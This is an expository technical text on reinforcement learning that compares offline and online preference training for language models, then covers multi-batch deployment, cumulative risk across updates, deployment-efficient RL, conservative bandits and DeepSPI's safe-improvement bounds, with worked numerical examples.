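Offline and online methods for training language models can be compared using the same human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced in 2023, can do this offline by training on a fixed set of these comparisons. An online method has the current model write new replies and scores them with a separate *preference model* trained on the same comparisons, so the learner gets no new information about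 what people want.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether fresh replies help under these conditions. They used four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, and relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline learner trained directly on these labels. For the online learner, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to score new replies. Both learners were language models with 770 million parameters and used the same loss function, which is related to DPO's.

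The best online policies beat the best offline policies on all four datasets, and online training generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. The offline learner was tuned over learning rates, training lengths and penalty strengths, while the online learner used one fixed setting, so better tuning of the online learner doesn't explain the gap.

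Tang and colleagues then ran a version of the tandem experiment. They saved all the replies and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. This helped very little except on the chat data, where the result came close to the online one. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the replies have to come from a recent model, but not exactly the current one. With a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred reply in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Still, a purely offline learner couldn't have used this method, because someone had to run the online learner first to get the data.

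Training offline on better replies didn't close the gap either. Pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, produced only a slight improvement. Pairs in which at least one reply came from the starting model worked better. The gap narrowed slowly as models got larger, but it remained at 11 billion parameters.

Part of the problem is that the loss function rewards a model for making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, but doesn't fix the probability of either. Suppose each has a probability of 2%, and training lowers the preferred reply to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss has improved because the preferred reply is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to replies outside the pair, which may be good or bad. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred replies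 did become less likely during training, especially offline. The offline models picked the better reply in 60–70% of the recorded pairs, compared with less than 50% for the online models, yet the online models wrote better replies. When probability moves to a bad reply, an online learner will soon write that reply and receive a low score for it.

This correction is weaker than in Atari or the telephone example, where new data include the true reward. Here the preference model supplies the score, and it became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled pairs. On every dataset, both kinds of training first improved the replies and then made them worse. Without new human judgements, the online learner can't check whether people like its new replies, so it too can safely move only a limited distance from its labelled data.

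### Newer comparisons and the case for offline training

Tang and colleagues used an artificial judge and models that are small by current standards. More recent studies of other models mostly agree that the source of the replies matters. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own replies. When it trained on replies from aya-3B, with everything else unchanged, it improved by at most 1.7 points and often stayed the same or got slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the replies rather than to their quality. That may be right, but aya-3B is also much smaller, so this comparison alone can't rule out quality.

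*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new replies from the current model after each update. As the model improves, its samples cover good replies better, which speeds up the next round. The paper proves that any learner restricted to samples from the starting model needs a number of samples that grows at least as 1/ε², where ε is the error, multiplied by a factor that is larger when those samples cover good replies poorly. Halving the error therefore quadruples the minimum number of samples. The paper describes the difference in overhead between the two approaches as exponential.

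However, an online method often adds a preference model as well as fresh replies, and the preference model may account for some of the advantage. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which the explicit preference model was a key factor. Its proposed method trains such a model on the fixed data and uses the predicted preferences to train the policy offline. The lack of a preference model doesn't fully explain the results of Tang and colleagues, because their shuffled data already carried labels from one, and offline training on most of the datasets still fell short of online training.

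Offline training is also cheaper. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods need frequent judgements from a person or a reward model during training. One compromise is to generate pairs with the model's own replies once, before training begins, and mix them with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) similarly uses the model's own output to train agents for long research tasks, where online training is expensive. The fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and the two highest-scoring attempts are paired with the two lowest-scoring ones, which gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Training is offline after that, but it starts with data close to the model's own behaviour, the property that helped most in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

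*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that some published explanations for offline training's poor results apply specifically to DPO, so a better offline loss might change the comparison in some settings. Developers have not settled on one approach. The technical report for the open model family *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes tests of offline DPO, online DPO and several combinations of the two.

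The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that fresh replies also have a limit, because online preference training can only use what the model writes. A good reply that the model almost never produces therefore almost never receives a score. A fixed dataset written by people or a stronger model can contain such replies from the start.

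## Between one batch and continuous interaction

Most systems in daily use fall between learning from a single batch and changing policy every few minutes, because they receive new data in large blocks and are updated only occasionally. A clinic might update its telephone system a few times a year, for example, so each policy handles thousands of calls and a bad update stays in use for months.

### Users who may not come back

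*Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) models this situation as a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on all past data, a group of users enrols, and the policy serves them, producing new data. The goal is the highest total return over all users in all rounds. The number of users matters as much as the return from each, and it depends on how well earlier policies served users.

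In the simplest version of the model, the number of users each user brings to the next round depends only on that user's own experience. The model also assumes that the policies eventually settle on one final policy, good or bad. If users of the final policy bring in one user or fewer on average, the users eventually run out, unless each brings exactly one. If they bring in more than one on average, the number of users either grows geometrically or falls to zero by chance.

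Suppose each caller has a 60% chance of bringing two callers to the next round and otherwise brings none, for an average of 1.2. Starting from one caller, the chance that the callers eventually run out is two thirds. From ten callers it is 1.7%, and from a hundred it is negligible. If a worse policy lowers the 60% to 50%, the average is 1 and the callers are certain to run out, however many there were at the start. (The paper's general lower bound on the chance of growth is much looser. In this example it gives no information below about 180 callers.)

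This helps to decide when a safe update is preferable. A service with few users and an average above 1 should be cautious, because one bad round could do it a lot of harm. A service with many users can take some risk. If the average is below 1, caution only delays the loss of all users, and a risky update may be the better choice. Laroche and Tachet des Combes suggest estimating from past rounds how the users' returns affect enrolment. Higher returns don't always attract more users, since some systems, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attracted attention by failing in an entertaining way.

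Caution also has a drawback when data is collected over several batches. The policy chosen now determines what the next batch contains, and a safe update tends to avoid the most informative actions. While the menu has too few trials, SPIBB keeps opening with it on 2% of calls, as the baseline does, so trials slowly accumulate over the rounds. But if the baseline never opens with the menu, SPIBB never does either, so it can't learn whether the menu is better, however many calls it handles, and may never converge to the best policy.

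An unlucky start can have the same result. Suppose the menu really succeeds 70% of the time and the open question 50%, and the count threshold is 10. The chance that at most four of the first ten menu calls succeed is about 5%. If that happens, SPIBB moves all of the menu's probability to the open question, so later batches contain no menu calls to correct the mistake.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes recommend running several policies side by side, including a safe older one. Diverse exploration (Cohen et al., 2018) similarly deploys several policies that have each passed a safety test. The data then cover more actions than one policy would try, but each additional test is another chance to accept a bad policy.

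### Risks that add up over the rounds

If each of 20 updates has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%, so the combined guarantee is worthless. This limit, the *union bound*, holds however the failures are related. If they were independent, the chance would be 64%. To keep the total at 5% under the union bound, each update can have at most a 0.25% chance of failing. If each update tests five policies, there are 100 tests, and the limit drops to 0.05% per test.

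The data requirement grows fairly slowly as δ gets stricter. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.25% doubles the data needed with Hoeffding's inequality and multiplies the data needed with the t-test by about 2.9 for large samples. In the count formula for the 25-square grid, the requirement rises by only 12%.

Adding the tests' failure probabilities is valid only if each stated probability is correct, so each round must test its candidate on records that weren't used to choose it. A new deployment can supply these records.

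Margins also add up when each new policy becomes the next baseline. With ζ = 0.01, twenty updates can lower performance by 0.2 even if every update meets its guarantee. The telephone system's performance would fall from 0.496 to 0.296, slightly below the 0.3 of a system that always opens with the menu. Shrinking the margins takes much more data than shrinking δ. Data requirements grow with 1/ζ², so dividing a margin of 0.01 by 20 takes 400 times as much data.

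A less demanding solution is to compare every candidate with the original baseline. The total permitted loss then stays at ζ, although the guarantee no longer protects improvements made along the way. Deployment also provides a check that a batch learner lacks. After 1,000 calls, the clinic can estimate the success rate of the policy in use with a standard error of 0.016, without importance weights. It would probably notice a fall of 0.05 since the first policy and could then go back.

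### Learning in five to ten deployments

A method that updates its policy less often has fewer chances to fail. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020), Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues proposed counting how many different policies collect data during learning, separately from how much data they collect. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, changes its policy after every transition, so it deploys 100,000 to a million policies on common robot tasks. ME-TRPO, which applies TRPO inside learned models, deploys 100 to 300.

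Their own method, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated robots in five to ten deployments, each of which collected 100,000 or 200,000 transitions. After each deployment, it works as follows:

1. Train several neural-network models of the environment on all the data so far.
2. Train a network to imitate the policy that collected the latest batch, and restart from that network.
3. Improve the policy with many trust-region steps on trajectories simulated by the models, switching between models at random on every turn.
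4. Deploy the result.

Between deployments, the trust region moves along with the policy, as in the earlier section on repeated steps. The paper's bound on the total distance from the data grows in proportion to the number of steps. With TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01, the bound exceeds the largest possible total variation after 15 steps, even if the imitation is perfect. The next deployment resets that distance.

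BREMEN made good progress on all four robots under these limits. SAC, ME-TRPO and two offline algorithms, BCQ and BRAC, often made hardly any with the same number of deployments. With unlimited deployments, SAC learned much more from the same number of transitions than BREMEN did.

A separate test with a single batch suggests why BREMEN needs so few rounds. These are the average returns from 50,000 transitions, a twentieth of the usual amount:

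| Robot | Data-collecting policy | Imitation | BCQ | BRAC | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1191 | 1270 | 1329 | −878 | 1347 |
| HalfCheetah | 4138 | 4230 | 1319 | −597 | 5823 |
| Hopper | 1128 | 1249 | 1178 | 1277 | 1632 |
| Walker2d | 1376 | 1420 | 1841 | 976 | 2280 |

With a million transitions, BREMEN reached 3328, 8055, 2058 and 2346. Matsushima and colleagues say that BCQ and BRAC can't even beat imitation on the smaller batches, which is slightly too strong because BCQ clearly does on Walker2d. BREMEN also had an advantage because it assumes that the reward of any state is known.

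None of this guarantees safety. The experiments started from a random policy, whose performance could not fall much, and BREMEN deploys each new policy without testing it first. Matsushima and colleagues say that each policy needs validation before deployment, and that safe and efficient learning from scratch is still an open problem.

The number of deployments needed depends on how many episodes each one collects. The combination lock from the previous section, with four actions and ten positions, gives a rough example. Suppose each deployment repeats the correct actions found so far and then acts at random. Reaching the end with a probability of about 96% takes about 3.4 million episodes in a single deployment, about 3,200 in each of two, or about 300 in each of three. Adding a second and third deployment therefore saves millions of episodes here, while a fourth would save little more.

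### Paying for trials out of earlier surplus

The lock learner spends most of its episodes in dead ends, which a clinic couldn't accept. *Conservative exploration* puts a limit on such losses. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies it for *bandits*, problems in which the same choice comes up repeatedly and there are no states. Its example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time.

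Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default action and μ(a_i) that of the action chosen in round i. The requirement is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu(a_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad\text{for every } t ,$$

where α is the fraction that the learner may lose. The left side minus the right is the *budget*. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to it, and a worse action can use that up.

In the telephone system, suppose the default is the open question, with a success rate of 0.5, and α is 0.1. Each open question adds 0.05 to the budget. Because a menu call might have no chance of success, the system must assume it uses 0.45 of the budget, so nine open questions allow one trial of the menu. After 1,000 calls, the system has tried the menu 100 times. At the menu's true success rate of 0.3, the expected number of bookings is 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3 = 480, compared with 500 for the default alone and a required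 minimum of 450.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, also uses the trials' results. It computes a range of plausible success rates for each opening and selects the one whose range has the highest upper end. If the lowest plausible budget after using that opening is negative, it uses the default instead. As the lower end of the menu's range rises, the algorithm deducts less for past trials, which leaves more of the budget for new ones.

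With Wu and colleagues' simplest formula for the range and δ = 0.05, the lower end of the menu's range stays at zero for about 480 trials if 30% of them succeed. The upper end falls below 0.5 after about 1,200 trials, spread over nearly 10,000 calls, and the trials stop. By then the clinic has lost about 240 bookings, or 5% of what the default would have brought in. The formula allows for noisier rewards than yes-or-no outcomes, and Wu and colleagues also give a tighter one. A single δ covers all the rounds because the ranges are wide enough to hold in every round at once.

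A simpler method is to build up the full allowance for losses before starting to learn. If an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose up to 300 bookings while learning, the clinic would use the default for 6,000 calls and then let the algorithm run freely. Wu and colleagues show that this method multiplies the total loss from learning, measured against always using the best action, while Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount to it. They also prove that some added loss is unavoidable.

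Conservative exploration lets the system use an action that is probably worse, as long as earlier calls have gained enough to offset the loss. Today's policy can therefore be worse than both yesterday's and the baseline, but the guarantee counts every call, including those that only gather evidence. Conservative policy iteration guarantees that each policy is better than the last, but doesn't count the calls with random actions needed to achieve this.

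Other versions of the requirement are stricter. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every round must reach a fraction 1−α of the baseline's reward, so earlier surplus can't make up for a bad round. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards actually received instead of their expected values, so a run of bad luck counts against the learner. This is workable in that setting because the default gives a known, constant reward.

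### When a trial changes what follows

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to problems with states, where going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. Suppose the clinic tries a script that never reads dates back to callers. When it returns to the old script, many people are calling to correct wrong appointments, so the old script does worse than usual for a while. An action can also look harmless when it is taken but lead to states from which no policy can meet the requirement.

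Even stating the requirement is difficult. The best policy can violate a requirement on actual rewards through bad luck, and nobody can check one that averages over everything the algorithm might have done, because the algorithm runs only once. Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies the algorithm actually ran with the baseline's over the same period. When every episode has a fixed length and starts from the same state, this works just as in a bandit, with whole policies in place of actions.

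Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, finds all models that are plausible given the data and picks the policy that performs best in the most favourable one. It runs this policy only if the requirement would still hold under a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise runs the baseline. Data collected while running the baseline also improve the model. They prove that the requirement holds throughout with high probability, and that the algorithm still learns under this restriction.

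The proof assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage, such as losing callers for good in the multi-batch model. CUCRL2 also needs a table of states and actions. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) extends the approach to model-free algorithms, using importance sampling with capped weights.

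### DeepSPI: checking the model only where the policy goes

A learner cannot keep a table of states when its input is images. DeepSPI, an algorithm Delgrange and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the reasoning of batch SPI to such problems during online training. One neural network, the *encoder*, compresses each state into a short description, and others predict the reward and the next description. Together they form a *world model*.

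Batch theorems need an error bound for every state-action pair. Delgrange and colleagues replace these bounds with two averages over the current policy's own data. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average distance between the predicted and the actual next descriptions. Let D be the largest importance ratio between the new policy and the current one. The real improvement is then at least the improvement in the model minus

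$$\zeta = \ell\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where ℓ is the average episode length under the current policy and K measures how sharply the model's values can change between similar descriptions.

The bound requires D to be below 1/γ. On each turn, the new policy can make a rarely visited path up to D times as likely, so after k turns it can be D^k times as likely. Discounting multiplies the weight of what happens there by γ^k. If γD is below 1, the combined factor (γD)^k shrinks as k grows, and the total error stays finite. The theorem also assumes that γ is above ½, that episodes always end, that the model's predictions don't change too abruptly between similar descriptions, and that the encoder stays fixed during the update.

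This solves the problem in the example from the first section, where the model assigned a reward of 20 to a region that had only negative rewards. For γ = 0.99, the ratio must stay below about 1.01. An action that the policy takes once in 1,000 visits can then rise to only 1.01 in 1,000, so the policy can't jump into the unknown region, however good it looks in the model. But the limit also slows improvement. The telephone system's menu would need more than 300 rounds to go from 2% of calls to half. On a fixed batch, the 1% limit would apply to the total change.

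The model must also be extremely accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes last 100 turns, L_P is zero and the average reward error is 0.001. Then ζ is about 30. If no advantage in the model is above 1, an update with this D can gain at most 0.5 in the model. For the theorem to guarantee any improvement, the reward error would have to be below about 0.000017.

A further version estimates the two errors from samples, includes a δ, and requires the encoder to use a finite set of descriptions. With the same numbers, rewards between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof requires about 530 trillion transitions per update to limit the sampling error to 1. Averaging over the policy's own data makes the errors measurable in large problems, but the guarantee still requires an impractical amount of data.

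### Two states that look the same

The encoder can cause a separate failure. In another example from Delgrange and colleagues, the learner reaches one state 90% of the time and a second state 10% of the time. The current policy acts the same way in both, with nearly the same result, so the encoder gives them the same description. A rarely used action has a reward of 2 in the first state and −20 in the second. The learner discovers the reward of 2 and switches to this action, but it can't tell the states apart, so it uses it in both. Its average reward is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

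For this case, another theorem shows that if the model's errors are small, states with similar descriptions also have similar values under any nearby policy, except for a small share of the states in the data. A dangerous state may be rare enough to be among those exceptions.

Delgrange and colleagues tested this in a small maze with two corridors, using a clipping range narrow enough to match the theorem. Moving up from the last cell brings a large reward in one corridor and a large penalty in the other. PPO's encoder gave the two cells the same description, so PPO learned to avoid moving up in either and got a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished the cells and reached about 8.

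### Results on 57 Atari games

DeepSPI uses PPO's clipped objective but subtracts the model's errors from each advantage, so the clipping also applies to the errors. This matters because the policy acts on the encoder's descriptions, so training the encoder also changes the policy. DeepMDP, an earlier method, reduces the model's errors as a separate training goal, which can push the policy out of its neighbourhood.

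The main experiment used 57 Atari games with added randomness and eight runs per game for each method. DeepSPI's combined scores were higher than those of PPO and of PPO with DeepMDP's training objectives. DeepSPI predicted the next description more accurately than DeepMDP, but it did not predict the reward more accurately. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

Delgrange and colleagues say that DeepSPI achieves this while keeping its theoretical guarantees, but that claim is too strong for these runs. The runs used a clipping limit of 0.1, which allows ratios up to 1.1 in the objective, and a γ of 0.99, for which the theorems about the model require ratios below about 1.01. As with PPO, clipping also doesn't strictly keep ratios within the limit. The experiment compares scores and doesn't test how often an update made the policy worse.

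A variant called DreamSPI is closer to what the improvement theorem describes, because it trains the policy entirely on trajectories simulated by the world model. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than PPO's and DeepMDP's.
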